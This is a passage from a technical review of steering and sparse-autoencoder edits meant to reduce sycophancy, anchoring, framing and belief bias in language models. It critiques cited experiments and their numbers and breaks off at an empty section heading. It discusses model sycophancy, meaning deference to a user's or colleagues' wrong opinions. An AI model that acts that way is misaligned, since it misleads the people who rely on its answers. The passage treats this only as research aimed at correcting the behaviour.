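Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz also found that the average difference between the prompts pointed in a similar direction from layer 26 to layer 35, but only about half of the top 100 features were the same at layers 26 and 27. They interpret this as the features changing rapidly between layers while the overall direction stays stable. However, if each layer has its own SAE, feature 500 at one layer need not match feature 500 at the next, so different feature numbers are weak evidence that the represented content has changed.

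Dense steering did better than ablation. Subtracting twice the average difference between the prompts at layer 29 corrected 21.9% of the biased answers, and the model still answered 91.2% of the control prompts correctly. Sorting the cases into two clusters and using a separate direction for each corrected 29.2% of the biased answers, but only 73.0% of the control answers remained correct.

If both percentages refer to the same 135 questions, the single direction corrected about 30 answers and spoiled about 12 control answers, while the two directions corrected about 39 and spoiled about 36. An edit that removed only the influence of the colleagues' opinion would not change the control answers, so much of the apparent gain from using two directions may be disruption. The results may also be too favourable because the single direction was an average over the same cases it was tested on. The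 suggested answer was always wrong, so the experiment doesn't show whether the edited model would still benefit from colleagues who were right.

### Spread over features, concentrated in components

Edits that don't use SAEs suggest a less scattered mechanism. In *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, Noël examined eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and traced sycophancy in ten of them to the strongest directions of a single MLP weight matrix. Weakening the strongest direction steadily reduced the rate of sycophantic answers to forced-choice questions, and strengthening it induced sycophancy. Because this edit changes the model's weights, it applies to every prompt.

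Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, instead trained linear classifiers to detect when a model switches from a correct to an incorrect answer. The classifiers could detect the switch from the residual stream, the MLPs and the attention heads. Steering with the classifiers' directions worked best in a few attention heads in the middle layers.

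These two results differ on which components matter, but neither contradicts the failure in MedGemma. Even if only a few components write a direction into the residual stream, an SAE may split that direction over hundreds of features. Something similar happened in Gemma 3 4B, where dense steering worked with the English direction but feature edits failed. The MedGemma study's description of the bias as "distributed" therefore applies to how one set of SAEs divides it, and the bias may be much more compact in other units. The studies also used different models and tests, and MedGemma was responding to colleagues rather than to a user.

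The location may also depend on what a researcher measures. Activation patching, again without an SAE, suggests that a user's opinion shifts the preferred output in late layers and causes a deeper divergence in the model's representations. An edit that reverses only the output shift could restore the right answer on a multiple-choice test without removing the divergence in the representations.

*Refusal and sycophancy under LlamaScope*, a forum post, compares the SAE features for refusal and sycophancy in one model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It concludes that the two behaviours do not share features in the residual stream. If this is right, an edit might reduce sycophancy without changing how often the model refuses.

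The evidence is thin, though. The comparison leaves out interactions between layers, so a feature for one behaviour could still influence a feature for the other at a later layer. The SAEs also come from the base model. The social pressure in the prompts came from three other AIs that supposedly agreed on a random wrong answer, so again it did not come from a user's opinion.

One of the post's checks is more useful for planning an edit. At the token where the model makes its decision, a sycophancy feature had an activation of 1.02 on prompts with the pressure and 0.096 on neutral ones. Ablating it could change the bias shift if its direction also affects the answer. But on neutral prompts the feature was active on logical and mathematical notation, so ablating it at every token might interfere with reasoning.

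Better examples may help isolate the direction for sycophancy. Researchers usually compare sycophantic replies with non-sycophantic ones, but these can also differ in other ways, such as tone or length. They can instead generate replies that become more sycophantic in steps and look for activations that rise in proportion. These "cascading linear features" form linearly separable subspaces and allow more selective steering away from sycophancy than simple pairs do. The steps would still have to include justified agreement, because otherwise a feature for agreement in general would rise with them too.

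### Edits that depend on the prompt

Some methods adjust the edit to each prompt. Sparse Activation Fusion, from *Mitigating Sycophancy in Language Models via Sparse Activation Fusion* (2025), estimates how much the user biases the model on each query and counteracts that bias in the sparse features. *Sparse Activation Fusion reduces sycophancy via inference-time intervention* (2026), a brief summary of that work, reports that sycophancy fell from 63% to 39%, and that accuracy doubled when the user held an incorrect opinion.

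This is a larger improvement than feature steering achieved on factual answers in Gemma and Llama, although the tests aren't comparable. The approach also fits the problem better, because an edit that depends on the user's influence can change the model's response to the biased prompt without changing its response to the control. But these figures are for users who are wrong. The method would also have to distinguish undue influence from useful information, which could be tested by measuring accuracy when users are right.

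The forum post *LLM sycophancy control with dynamic inhibitory regulation* reports that ablating a group of sycophancy directions in GPT-2 and Gemma 2B reduced MMLU performance by 10%. The author then used an SAE feature at layer 12 and edited the residual stream only when its component along that feature's direction exceeded a threshold. This should reduce damage on unrelated prompts, but the edit depends on how strongly the direction is present, not on whether the user is wrong.

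A feature that tracks whether an answer is true could avoid this problem. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, another forum post, breaks down dense steering vectors for sycophancy into SAE features in a Phi model. Some individual features from these vectors seem to respond to truth. On MMLU questions, such features were most active on the correct answer 56.1% of the time. Chance is 25% with four options, and the model itself scores 68.8%.

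Steering with such a feature would be limited by the model's knowledge. Although the steering would not favour disagreement in itself, a feature that picks the wrong answer in over 40% of cases could often make the model disagree with a user who is right.

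## Do edits reduce biases of judgement and reasoning?

Dense steering can make models more accurate on logic puzzles where belief bias causes errors, although part of the gain seems to come from correcting a tendency to favour one answer. The evidence on anchoring and framing is much weaker. The broadest experiment on judgement biases used dense steering, and its directions did no better than random ones. There seems to be no published test of an SAE feature edit on anchoring or framing. The closest sparse experiment changed how much money a model gives away, which is a preference rather than a bias.

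### Four families of bias

In *CogBias*, Huang and colleagues (not the group that patched anchoring in Llama) sorted cognitive biases into four families and tested each family with one existing dataset. The last column of the table gives the range across GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B before any edit.

| Family | Biases in the definition | What the dataset tests | Result without an edit |
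|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Anchoring, neglect of base rates, sunk costs, status quo | The 30 biases of Malberg and colleagues | Average answer falls by 3–8 points |
| Information processing | Framing, availability, repetition, misperceived randomness | Whether the order of two texts decides which one the model prefers | 30–66% of choices depend on order |
| Social | Confirmation bias, overconfidence | Stereotyped answers in BBQ | 83–91% correct on ambiguous questions |
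| Response | Sycophancy, agreement, wordiness | Whether the order of options decides the answer to an opinion question | First option chosen 77–79% of the time (37% by chance) |

The datasets cover less than the definitions suggest. For example, framing is defined as an information-processing bias, but the only framing questions are in the judgement dataset. That dataset also includes loss aversion and hyperbolic discounting (an excessive preference for immediate rewards over later ones). The steering experiments used 100 examples per family of biases, or about three per judgement bias if the sample was spread evenly, so they give no separate results for anchoring, framing or hyperbolic discounting.

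Prompting did not solve the problem either. Huang and colleagues told the models to think carefully and use only objective facts, or gave them a similar warning suited to the task. This made the order of options matter much less in opinion questions, but on the judgement questions the share of answers that matched the control answer fell by 4.4 percentage points. That share rose from 18% to 24% for framing but fell from 43% to 22% for hyperbolic discounting, the largest drop among the 30 biases.

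### A direction for the bias or for the instruction?

Huang and colleagues then used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, to look for the biases inside Llama and Qwen. They first compared biased prompts with versions that also contained a warning against bias. The probes distinguished the two with over 99% accuracy, even at the first layer. They concluded that the probes had only detected the warning.

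Huang and colleagues therefore added "reasoning guidance" to both versions of the prompt. For judgement, they told the model in one version that similar past examples "often provide reliable indicators of future performance", and in the other that they do not. The rest of the prompt is identical. The probes still reached a mean accuracy of 97.8%, with 99.8% for judgement, 98.2% for information processing, 93.9% for social biases and 99.2% for response biases. They take this as evidence that the models represent the biases themselves.

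This conclusion doesn't follow. Both versions now contain an instruction, but the instructions are opposites, so a probe can succeed by detecting which one is present. The biasing cue, such as an anchor, is the same in both versions, so the resulting direction represents the difference between telling the model to trust a heuristic and telling it to distrust one.

The new probes also fail one of the researchers' own checks. The researchers had argued that high accuracy at early layers points to a superficial cue, because a real representation of the bias should take several layers to form. For judgement, the 99.8% accuracy appears to be an average over all 80 layers. If so, the layers' shortfalls from 100% add up to about 14 percentage points, and every layer, including the earliest, must have scored at least 86%.

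An instruction to trust a heuristic might still activate the same direction as the bias. Steering can test this, because if they share a direction, subtracting it should reduce the effect of a biasing cue.

### Steering against the four families

Huang and colleagues scaled each direction to length 1, multiplied it by a strength and subtracted it at every token position, one layer at a time. The best settings reduced their bias score, the share of responses that count as biased, by 26–32%. The table gives the average reduction for the two models and the settings that achieved it.

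| Family | Reduction in bias score | Llama: layer and strength | Qwen: layer and strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | 27.9% | Layer 15, 2.6 | Layer 0, 3.0 |
| Information processing | 28.4% | Layer 10, 3.0 | Layer 0, 3.0 |
| Social | 29.7% | Layer 15, 1.7 | Layer 10, 0.4 |
| Response | 26.0% | Layer 15, 1.6 | Layer 10, 0.3 |

They conclude that judgement and information-processing biases need strong edits at early layers, while social and response biases need only weak edits at middle layers. The difference in strength appears in both models, but the difference in layers is clear only in Qwen. Both models have 80 layers and the final search covered none after layer 15, so even the "middle" layers are early.

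The more serious problem is that random directions worked about as well as the learned ones. At a strength of 1.5, the learned directions lowered the bias score by 0.120 on average, and random directions lowered it by 0.113. None of the eight comparisons, one for each combination of family and model, showed a statistically significant difference. Directions from one family also worked about as well on the others. Huang and colleagues argue that the learned directions have a small but systematic advantage, but that is hard to reconcile with random directions doing better in three of the eight comparisons.

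A random direction can lower the score by disrupting the model. In the judgement family, a response counts as biased if it differs from the answer to the control prompt, so a damaged model that always chooses the same option would look completely unbiased.

This also means that the steering results can't show what the direction encodes. If it encoded only an instruction to distrust heuristics, we might expect steering to backfire on judgement questions, as the warning in the prompt did. Steering lowered the bias score instead, but so did directions that encode nothing in particular. A better experiment would compute the direction from prompts with and without the biasing cue, and leave guidance out of both. It would also include questions where the heuristic gives the right answer, because a general distrust of heuristics would make the model worse on those.

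The reported effects on capability come from weaker edits than those that produced the 26–32% reductions. For the test on 25 benchmarks, Huang and colleagues chose settings at which the models still correctly answered at least half as many simple factual questions as they had before editing.

| Family | Llama: reduction in bias | Llama: change in accuracy | Qwen: reduction in bias | Qwen: change in accuracy |
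|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | 6.2% | +0.1 points | 13.5% | −19.0 points |
| Information processing | 4.7% | +0.3 points | 12.8% | −10.8 points |
| Social | 8.7% | −0.9 points | 14.3% | −0.3 points |
| Response | 7.1% | 0.0 points | 15.1% | −1.1 points |

Llama kept its capabilities, but only at a strength of 0.1, whereas the larger reductions in bias used strengths of 1.6–3.0. In a preliminary test with ten questions, such as the capital of France, its accuracy fell from 100% to 7% at a strength of 0.5 and to zero at 1.0. Qwen evidently tolerates stronger steering at some layers, since it still answered 60% of simple questions at a strength of 2.2. Even so, the steering that reduced its judgement bias by 13.5% also lowered its average benchmark score by 19 points. The averages are rough because a few benchmarks did not work properly. For example, unedited Qwen scored 1.5% on one set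 of reasoning problems, and steering appeared to raise that score by 21 points.

In CogBias, a large enough push in almost any direction lowers this bias score, so the paper doesn't show that a usable direction for judgement biases exists.

### Why plausible conclusions look valid

The evidence is better for belief bias, partly because researchers can separate logic from content. A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, and is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats" is valid, although its conclusion is false.

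For *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) wrote 1,280 syllogisms covering every combination of valid or invalid form and plausible or implausible conclusion. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct judged their validity correctly.

| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 60.9% |
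| Invalid | 67.5% | 98.0% |

Plausibility raises accuracy by 39 points on valid arguments and lowers it by 31 points on invalid ones. The belief bias is the average of the two, 35 points. Asking the model to reason step by step reduced the bias to 10 points. In Qwen3-14B, the same request reduced it from 21 points to about 1, so edits should be compared with this simple and effective prompt.

Bertolazzi and colleagues computed two dense directions to find out where the bias comes from. The validity direction runs from the average activation when the model answers "invalid" to the average when it answers "valid". The plausibility direction is computed the same way from true and false statements. The cosine similarity of the two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles, averaged 0.53–0.64. The validity direction was less similar to directions for harmlessness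 and for whether one word names a broader category than another, with cosine similarities between −0.17 and 0.13.

Adding the plausibility direction changed the model's judgements of validity, and adding the validity direction changed its judgements of truth. Across ten models, belief bias was stronger in those whose two directions were more similar. This suggests that models accept believable arguments because they represent "believable" and "valid" in partly the same way.

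The similarity may also come partly from the answers themselves. Bertolazzi and colleagues took the activations just before the model answered and grouped them by the answer it then gave. "True" and "valid" are close in meaning, so the directions may partly encode the next word. The comparison directions don't rule this out, because the answers behind them are less closely related.

If the directions do overlap this much, with a cosine similarity of 0.6, ablating the plausibility direction would also remove 36% of a signal along the validity direction. Bertolazzi and colleagues instead constructed vectors to separate the two concepts, and report that these reduced belief bias and improved accuracy.

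Feature ablation might have an advantage here, because it removes only a feature's own contribution and not everything along its direction. If an SAE has separate features for validity and plausibility, ablating one could therefore leave the other mostly intact. These dense experiments can't show whether existing SAEs have such features.

### Static and conditional steering

In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce belief bias in eight instruction-tuned models. They averaged the activations on arguments a model judged correctly, subtracted the average for those it judged wrongly, and added a multiple of the difference at the last token of each new argument. They edited layers about three-quarters of the way through the model, where probes detected validity and plausibility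 best.

The table shows the results on 2,400 test arguments for five of the models, at the best strength between −3 and 3. Lower is better in the last two columns.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Content effect before | Content effect after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2% | 73.6% | 44.0 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 85.1% | 30.8 | 14.0 |
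| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0% | 83.3% | 8.5 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.9% | 89.9% | 5.4 | 1.0 |

Steering helped six of the eight models, but not Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen2.5 3B. Adding four worked examples to the prompt lowered accuracy in six of the eight models.

The fall in the content effect is hard to interpret because Valentino and colleagues measure the effect differently from Bertolazzi and colleagues. Valentino's measure is the average of two accuracy gaps, one between plausible and implausible arguments and one between valid and invalid arguments of the same plausibility.

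| Imaginary model | Content effect, Valentino and colleagues | Belief bias, Bertolazzi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "valid" | 50 | 0 |
| Answers "valid" whenever the conclusion is plausible | 50 | 100 |

A model that always answers "valid", regardless of plausibility, gets the same content effect as a model whose answers depend only on plausibility. An edit could therefore lower the content effect just by correcting a preference for one answer.

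Static steering seems, at least in part, to move all answers towards "valid" or all towards "invalid", as the linear approximation predicts. Valentino and colleagues found that negative steering strengths generally improved accuracy on valid arguments and positive ones improved accuracy on invalid arguments. The gain in accuracy can still be real. Llama 3.2 1B may distinguish valid from invalid arguments fairly well but favour one answer, and a constant push towards the other would then help.

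To help the models that didn't respond, a method called K-CAST chooses the sign of the edit separately for each argument. It compares the argument's activation with stored activations from the training arguments. If most of the nearest ones belong to valid arguments, it pushes the model towards "valid", and otherwise towards "invalid". This raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B from 77.8% to 92.6% and reduced its content effect from 17.5 to 4.0. A simpler version, which compares each argument with just two averages, raised Llama's accuracy to 81.0%. Qwen2.5 3B gained almost no accuracy from either version.

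K-CAST acts as a second classifier. It uses labelled examples to decide whether an argument is valid, then pushes the model towards that answer. The result for Llama shows that the model's activations contain information about validity that its answers don't fully use. But the edit may just override the model's answer without making the model less sensitive to plausibility.

The static vectors transferred poorly to other tasks. Valentino and colleagues applied them to ProntoQA, which requires deductions from several premises, and to Rulebreakers, which tests whether a model detects when formal logic leads to a conclusion people would not accept.

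| Model | ProntoQA before | ProntoQA after | Rulebreakers before | Rulebreakers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.6% | 53.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.2% | 52.2% | 92.0% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.6% | 56.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |

The gains were at most 4 points, and Gemma lost 10 points on a task that also requires deduction. A vector that made the model rely more on logic in general should have improved its score on that task. As a side effect, perplexity on ordinary English text rose by 9% for Gemma, 4% for Qwen and 2% for Llama.

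### Steering towards abstract arguments

A more elaborate edit is based on the idea that plausibility can't mislead a model if the argument has no content. Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, paired ordinary syllogisms with abstract versions such as "All X need Y". They trained small networks, called Abstractors, to predict the model's activation on the abstract version from its activation on the ordinary one. When the model processes a new argument, the edit blends the predicted activation into the real one at several middle layers, more strongly towards the end of the text.

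Their main score multiplies accuracy by one minus the belief bias, so a model with 80% accuracy and a 30-point bias scores 56. Averaged over six models, the edit raised this score from 58.1 to 97.0 in English. Fine-tuning reached 95.9 and step-by-step reasoning 72.0. Unlike the content effect of Valentino and colleagues, this measure of belief bias does not rise when a model generally prefers to answer "valid", so the improvement is stronger evidence that plausibility has less influence on the answers.

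The Abstractors were trained only on English, but they also worked on translated syllogisms, so the edit doesn't depend on English words. The average score rose from 47.8 to 85.6 in six widely used languages, including French and Chinese, and from 52.0 to 68.4 in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

The Abstractor method may still depend on this task. The training and test sets contain the same 24 logical forms, and the translated arguments keep those forms. Training also used the correct answers, because each Abstractor learned to move an argument towards abstract examples with the same validity and away from those with the opposite validity. Like K-CAST, the method could partly work by classifying the argument and steering the model to the matching answer. Testing it on logical forms missing from the training data would help distinguish this kind of classification from a general separation of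 logic and content.

### From a dense direction to sparse features

Suppose that dense steering does reduce a bias. Whether a feature edit could do the same depends on how the SAE divides up the direction. Let $v$ be the average activation on biased prompts minus the average on control prompts. Since every activation is the SAE's copy plus the reconstruction error, the SAE equations give

$$v = \sum_i \left(\bar{z}_i^{\text{biased}} - \bar{z}_i^{\text{control}}\right) d_i + \left(\bar{e}^{\text{biased}} - \bar{e}^{\text{control}}\right)$$

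Bars mark averages. The sum has one term for every feature whose average activation differs between the two sets, and the last bracket is the part of the direction that no feature edit can change. Subtracting $v$ removes the whole sum and the last bracket, whereas ablating a few features removes only those features' terms.

For example, suppose subtracting $v$ raises the correct answer's lead over the biased answer by 1.5. If 0.6 of this comes from the reconstruction error and the remaining 0.9 comes equally from 300 features, each feature contributes 0.003. Ablating ten of them would raise the lead by 0.03, which is probably too little to change any answers.

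Success with dense steering is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee that feature edits will work. It isn't strictly necessary either, because ablation can reduce a bias shift that dense steering leaves unchanged.

### Giving money away

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the sparse part of such a direction is enough to change a numerical decision. In the dictator game, a player receives $100 and decides how much to give to a stranger. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct played the game under two prompts that differed in one word. On average, it gave away 49.1% as a "generous" decision maker and 22.1% as a "selfish" one, compared with 46.4% when the prompt used neither word.

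They searched SAEs on all 32 layers for features whose directions matched the difference in activations between the two prompts. They kept only features that matched consistently across nine pairs of prompts, which varied the sums of money and used synonyms such as "egoistic". This left 2,048 candidates out of more than 8 million features.

They counted how often each candidate feature was active on tasks used to represent quick, heuristic judgement (sentiment, stereotypes and common misconceptions) and on tasks used to represent deliberation (maths and multi-step reasoning). From these counts, they labelled 327 features as heuristic and 328 as deliberative, and left the rest unclassified. The heuristic features were more common in layers 13 to 20 and the deliberative ones in layers 21 to 26.

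Zhang and colleagues then ran the generous prompt but clamped features at the values they had under the selfish prompt. Clamping the deliberative features reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points, which is 38% of the 27-point gap between the two prompts. Clamping the heuristic features reduced it by 1.0 point, and clamping an equal number of unclassified features reduced it by 0.6.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a sparse edit of a bias shift, because it compares matched prompts and measures how much of the difference the edit removes. If the word "selfish" were an irrelevant cue, the result would count as a partial success. But the edit required hundreds of features across many layers, and the clamped values came from the matching prompt, which would not be available in normal use.

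The label "deliberative" may also be misleading. Maths problems contain many numbers, the game asks for a number, and some of the deliberative features promote words such as "zero", "split" and "50". The strong effect may therefore occur because number features influence numerical answers, rather than because giving depends on deliberation. Zhang and colleagues caution that the labels describe when features are active and don't show that the model has two human-like systems of thought.

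To steer the model, they multiplied each feature's direction by the difference in its activation between the two prompts and summed the results over the 655 labelled features. This is the sum in the formula for $v$, restricted to those features and without the reconstruction error. Adding the resulting vector under a neutral prompt moved the model towards an equal split, and subtracting it moved the model towards giving nothing.

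The same vector also changed the model's choices in other games. In the trust game, a player sends money to a partner, the amount triples on the way, and the partner may return some of it. The model sent 16.4% without an edit, 43.2% with the vector added and 2.8% with it subtracted. Adding the vector also raised contributions to a shared account and offers in a bargaining game.

Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model reuses the same representations in different social decisions. A simpler explanation is that the vector makes the model more likely to choose middling amounts over very small ones whenever it divides a sum of money. The vector can't just promote the number 50, because it also worked when the sum was $20, but it could promote the idea of a half.

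The control test doesn't rule out the possibility that the vector creates a preference for middling shares. The vector hardly changed the answers to three short maths puzzles, such as how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $12 together and the bat costs $10 more than the ball. But each puzzle has a single right answer and none involves dividing a sum into shares, so such a preference would have little effect on the answers.

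Two further tasks are better controls because the model divides $100 with no other person involved. In one, it chooses how much to put into an asset that is equally likely to double or become worthless. In the other, it chooses how much to invest for a 10% return after a year. Zhang and colleagues included them because risk and time preferences may be related to social preferences. They plot the answers but don't give averages. A shift in the same direction on both tasks would fit either their explanation or a general preference for middling amounts.

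Neither task measures a bias on its own, since a cautious or impatient investor isn't necessarily making a mistake. A test of short-term bias could offer a model $100 today or $110 in a week, and then $100 in a year or $110 in a year and a week. A model that takes the earlier money only in the first choice is treating the same one-week delay inconsistently. A successful edit would make the two answers more consistent, whereas an edit that only made the model more patient might change both.

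## How do features change across layers, and what follows for an edit?

A concept often has a different direction at each layer, and later layers can restore a signal that an earlier edit removed. An edit at one layer therefore tests only that layer. Most of the evidence comes from features for single words and from simple behaviours. Apart from one set of experiments on sycophancy, conclusions about cognitive biases are inferred from that evidence.

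### Four kinds of feature shift

The phrase "feature shift" covers four different changes, and each can spoil an edit in its own way.

Every layer adds its own output to the residual stream, so the direction that represents a concept, such as "this text is French", may differ between layer 10 and layer 20.

A feature can also appear, split or vanish. In *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) show that in Pythia-160M, a very small model, a feature for visual media terms is strongest in the early layers and fades with depth, while one for expressions of time grows stronger. Ablating either feature at a layer where it is weak would remove little activation. Some apparent splitting may come from the SAEs, because researchers usually train a separate one for each layer.

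Features with the same label can play different roles at different layers. An early feature mostly records what is in the input for later layers to use, while a late feature mostly makes particular words more or less likely. This may be why ablating the French feature in Gemma 3 left the model's comprehension intact.

Finally, fine-tuning can change which inputs activate a feature. Here the difference is between two versions of a model at the same layer.

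### Matching features across layers

To follow a feature from one layer to the next, a researcher has to match features from two separately trained SAEs. The simplest method is to compare the features' decoder directions by cosine similarity.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted a feature as matched if its cosine similarity with some feature at the next layer was at least 0.3. In Gemma 2 2B, 83% of the features at layer 0 had no match at layer 1. The unmatched share fell to 52% for the next step and to under 5% at later layers. In GPT-2 Small, the shares for the first two steps were 87% and 16%. A large change at the start makes sense because layer 0 mostly represents which token is present and has little information about the context.

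This rule can count poor matches, since two directions with a cosine of 0.3 are 73 degrees apart. Cho and colleagues also scored the similarity between the 50 main directions of each layer's features and those of the next layer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average from layer 5 onwards was 0.92 in GPT-2 Small but 0.51 in Gemma 2 2B. Gemma's main directions therefore change considerably between layers, even though nearly every later feature has a match.

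Another method matches features that are active on the same inputs. It can follow a concept whose direction changes between layers, but it also pairs different concepts that often occur together, such as "Eiffel" and "France". *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) requires both co-activation and similar directions. Its cosine threshold is only 0.10, which rules out opposed directions but admits nearly perpendicular ones.

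Both methods work best for a concept that persists. They can miss a computation that turns one concept into another, because the features for the two concepts need not point in the same direction. A cognitive bias may well depend on such a computation. In anchoring, for example, the model turns a number in the prompt into a preference for one of the answers. To find that connection, a researcher would have to ablate the earlier feature and record which later activations change.

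### A worked example

Suppose a concept has the direction $d = (1, 0)$ at layer 10 and $d' = (0.6, 0.8)$ at layer 20. Both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.6. A researcher finds $d$ at layer 10 and uses it for directional ablation at layer 20. One unit of the concept there becomes

$$d' - (d \cdot d')\,d = (0.6, 0.8) - 0.6\,(1, 0) = (0, 0.8)$$

The edit leaves 0.8 of the vector's length. A later component that reads along $d'$ would still receive $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ of the signal. If the cosine were 0.3, the edit would leave 0.95 of the length.

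Ablating the concept at layer 10 itself can work better or worse than the cosine suggests. To turn $d$ into $d'$, the layers in between must have added $(-0.4, 0.8)$. If they computed this addition from $d$, removing $d$ at layer 10 also prevents the addition, and none of the signal is left at layer 20. If they computed it from other information, the addition remains, and a component that reads along $d'$ still receives 0.4 of the original signal. Researchers can distinguish these cases only by making the edit and measuring layer 20 again.

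### How a removed signal can return

After an edit removes a feature, later layers can recover the information from other token positions. Suppose a user states a wrong opinion early in the prompt, and an edit at layer 12 removes a feature for that opinion at the last token. The tokens of the opinion still carry the information, so an attention head at layer 15 can copy it back to the last token. Editing every position would block this route, but it would also remove the feature wherever the model uses it for something else.

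Later layers can also recompute the feature from its components. A model that still represents "the user", "believes" and "option B" separately may be able to reconstruct the user's opinion from them.

Redundant features can substitute for one another, which has a similar effect on the output to repair by later layers, except that the signal never disappears. An experimenter can tell the two apart by measuring the signal immediately after the edit and again at later layers. If the signal falls and then rises, later layers have restored it.

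### Ablating features for single words

Cho and colleagues tested how the effect of ablating a feature depends on its layer. They searched 3.9 million features in six models for those that respond to a single word and its variants. Only a small fraction do, but they are convenient because the word provides an objective label.

The researchers ablated features whose decoder directions closely matched one token's embedding, the vector the model first uses to represent that token. They set each feature to zero, kept the reconstruction error, and measured how much that token's logit changed wherever the feature had been active. For comparison, they ablated other features of similar strength.

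Ablating the single-token features lowered the logit significantly more in 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer. Gemma 3 1B accounts for 24 of the 30 exceptions. The table compares the first and last quarters of the layers in the two Gemma models for which the study gives these averages. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the number of active features across a batch of tokens rather than per token.

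| Model and SAE | Change in logit, early layers | Change in logit, late layers | Disturbance of later layers, early edits relative to late ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | −0.006 | −0.182 | 16 times |
| Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope | −0.020 | −0.262 | 7 times |
| Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK | −0.070 | −0.229 | 7 times |
| Gemma 3 1B, Gemma Scope | −0.010 | −0.043 | 4 times |

Late ablations had a larger direct effect on the output, while early ones caused more disturbance in the layers that followed. The greater disturbance from early ablations may be partly due to the number of layers after them. In a model with 26 layers, an edit in the first quarter has about seven to nine times as many layers after it as an edit in the last quarter. If the total disturbance is a plain sum over those layers, the difference per layer could be small.

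The drop in the logit is also a narrow test. A feature for "dog" is active where "dog" has just occurred, so the logit there measures how likely the model is to repeat the word. An early feature probably serves mainly to pass on to later layers the information that the text mentions a dog, and it could do this without affecting the logit much. An early feature may therefore be important even if it has only a weak effect on the output.

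The selection method could also favour the expected result, because a direction that resembles a token's embedding may promote that token directly. Cho and colleagues tested this by comparing the selected features with others that had similar alignment, and the effect remained significant in eight of nine cases.

Features for numbers and digits had the largest effects of the main word categories. Ablating one lowered the logit by 0.52 on average, compared with 0.06 for an ordinary-noun feature. This is mildly encouraging for edits that target anchoring, because it suggests that number features influence which numbers the model produces. However, ablating them could also remove relevant numbers.

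### Redundancy in Llama Scope

The results differed between families of SAEs. The researchers used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at a middle layer into token scores as if it were the last layer. They ranked all tokens by these scores and checked whether the ablated feature's token stayed within twice its original rank. It did for 96–98% of features with Llama Scope, 62–71% with Gemma Scope in the two Gemma 2 models, and 91% with Gemma Scope in Gemma 3 1B.

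Cho and colleagues call this "recovery", but they measured the ranks at the same layer they edited. Later layers therefore could not have caused it, which points to redundancy within the layer. The ablations still had some effect. In a separate check on Llama Scope, 88% of them lowered the token's final logit, and about 70% changed it by more than 0.1.

The paper attributes the difference to how the SAEs were trained. But the Llama Scope results come only from Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model of the same size, and the paper doesn't test another SAE family on either, so the models themselves may be part of the explanation. Comparisons within the Gemma models do show that the choice of SAE matters, so a researcher should repeat an ablation with another SAE before attributing a failure to the model rather than the SAE.

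### Reasoning strategies in late layers

Features for more abstract behaviour seem easier to find late in a model. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for features that control five reasoning strategies, including backtracking and checking a result by another method. They first kept features whose decoder directions promoted words typical of a strategy, such as "another". They then steered with each of these features and asked a language model whether the continuation showed the strategy more clearly than the unedited one.

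In the tested layers of Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, candidate features were rare between layers 0 and 11 and common between layers 23 and 35. Steering worked poorly in the early layers but worked well after about layer 20. Steering with features from the last layer produced the intended strategy in 76% of cases on maths problems and 87% on science questions, averaged over Qwen and a DeepSeek model, compared with 62% and 72% for dense steering.

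The selection method may exaggerate the advantage of late layers. It selects features by their direct effect on output words, so it would miss an early feature that causes backtracking by activating other features in later layers. The tests of early layers used only features selected this way.

An edit after the last layer can change only which token the model picks next. Fang and colleagues' edit still changed the reasoning because the model continues from what it has written. Raising only the scores of the typical words worked much less well, with success rates of 41% and 49%, so the features did more than insert a keyword. They did not test a cognitive bias, but their results suggest that steering the model towards checking its work before it answers could help with a biased estimate. If the model answers at once with a single option, an edit this late can only favour some options over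 others.

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that features in later layers can be harder to steer with. They measured how strongly they had to add a feature's direction to raise the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. In Gemma 2 9B, 3% of the features at layer 20 failed to produce this increase, compared with 46% at layer 36. In Gemma 2 2B, the share rose from 12% at layer 20 to 27% at layer 22. In Llama 3.1 8B, every feature produced the increase at both layers tested.

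This doesn't necessarily contradict the results for reasoning strategies. Khan and colleagues used the same maximum strength at every layer, whereas Fang and colleagues tuned the strength for each feature. The residual stream usually grows with depth, so the same addition is relatively smaller at a late layer. Comparing layers at one fixed strength can therefore make a layer look unsuitable when the edit was only too weak.

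### Why edits at several layers double or cancel

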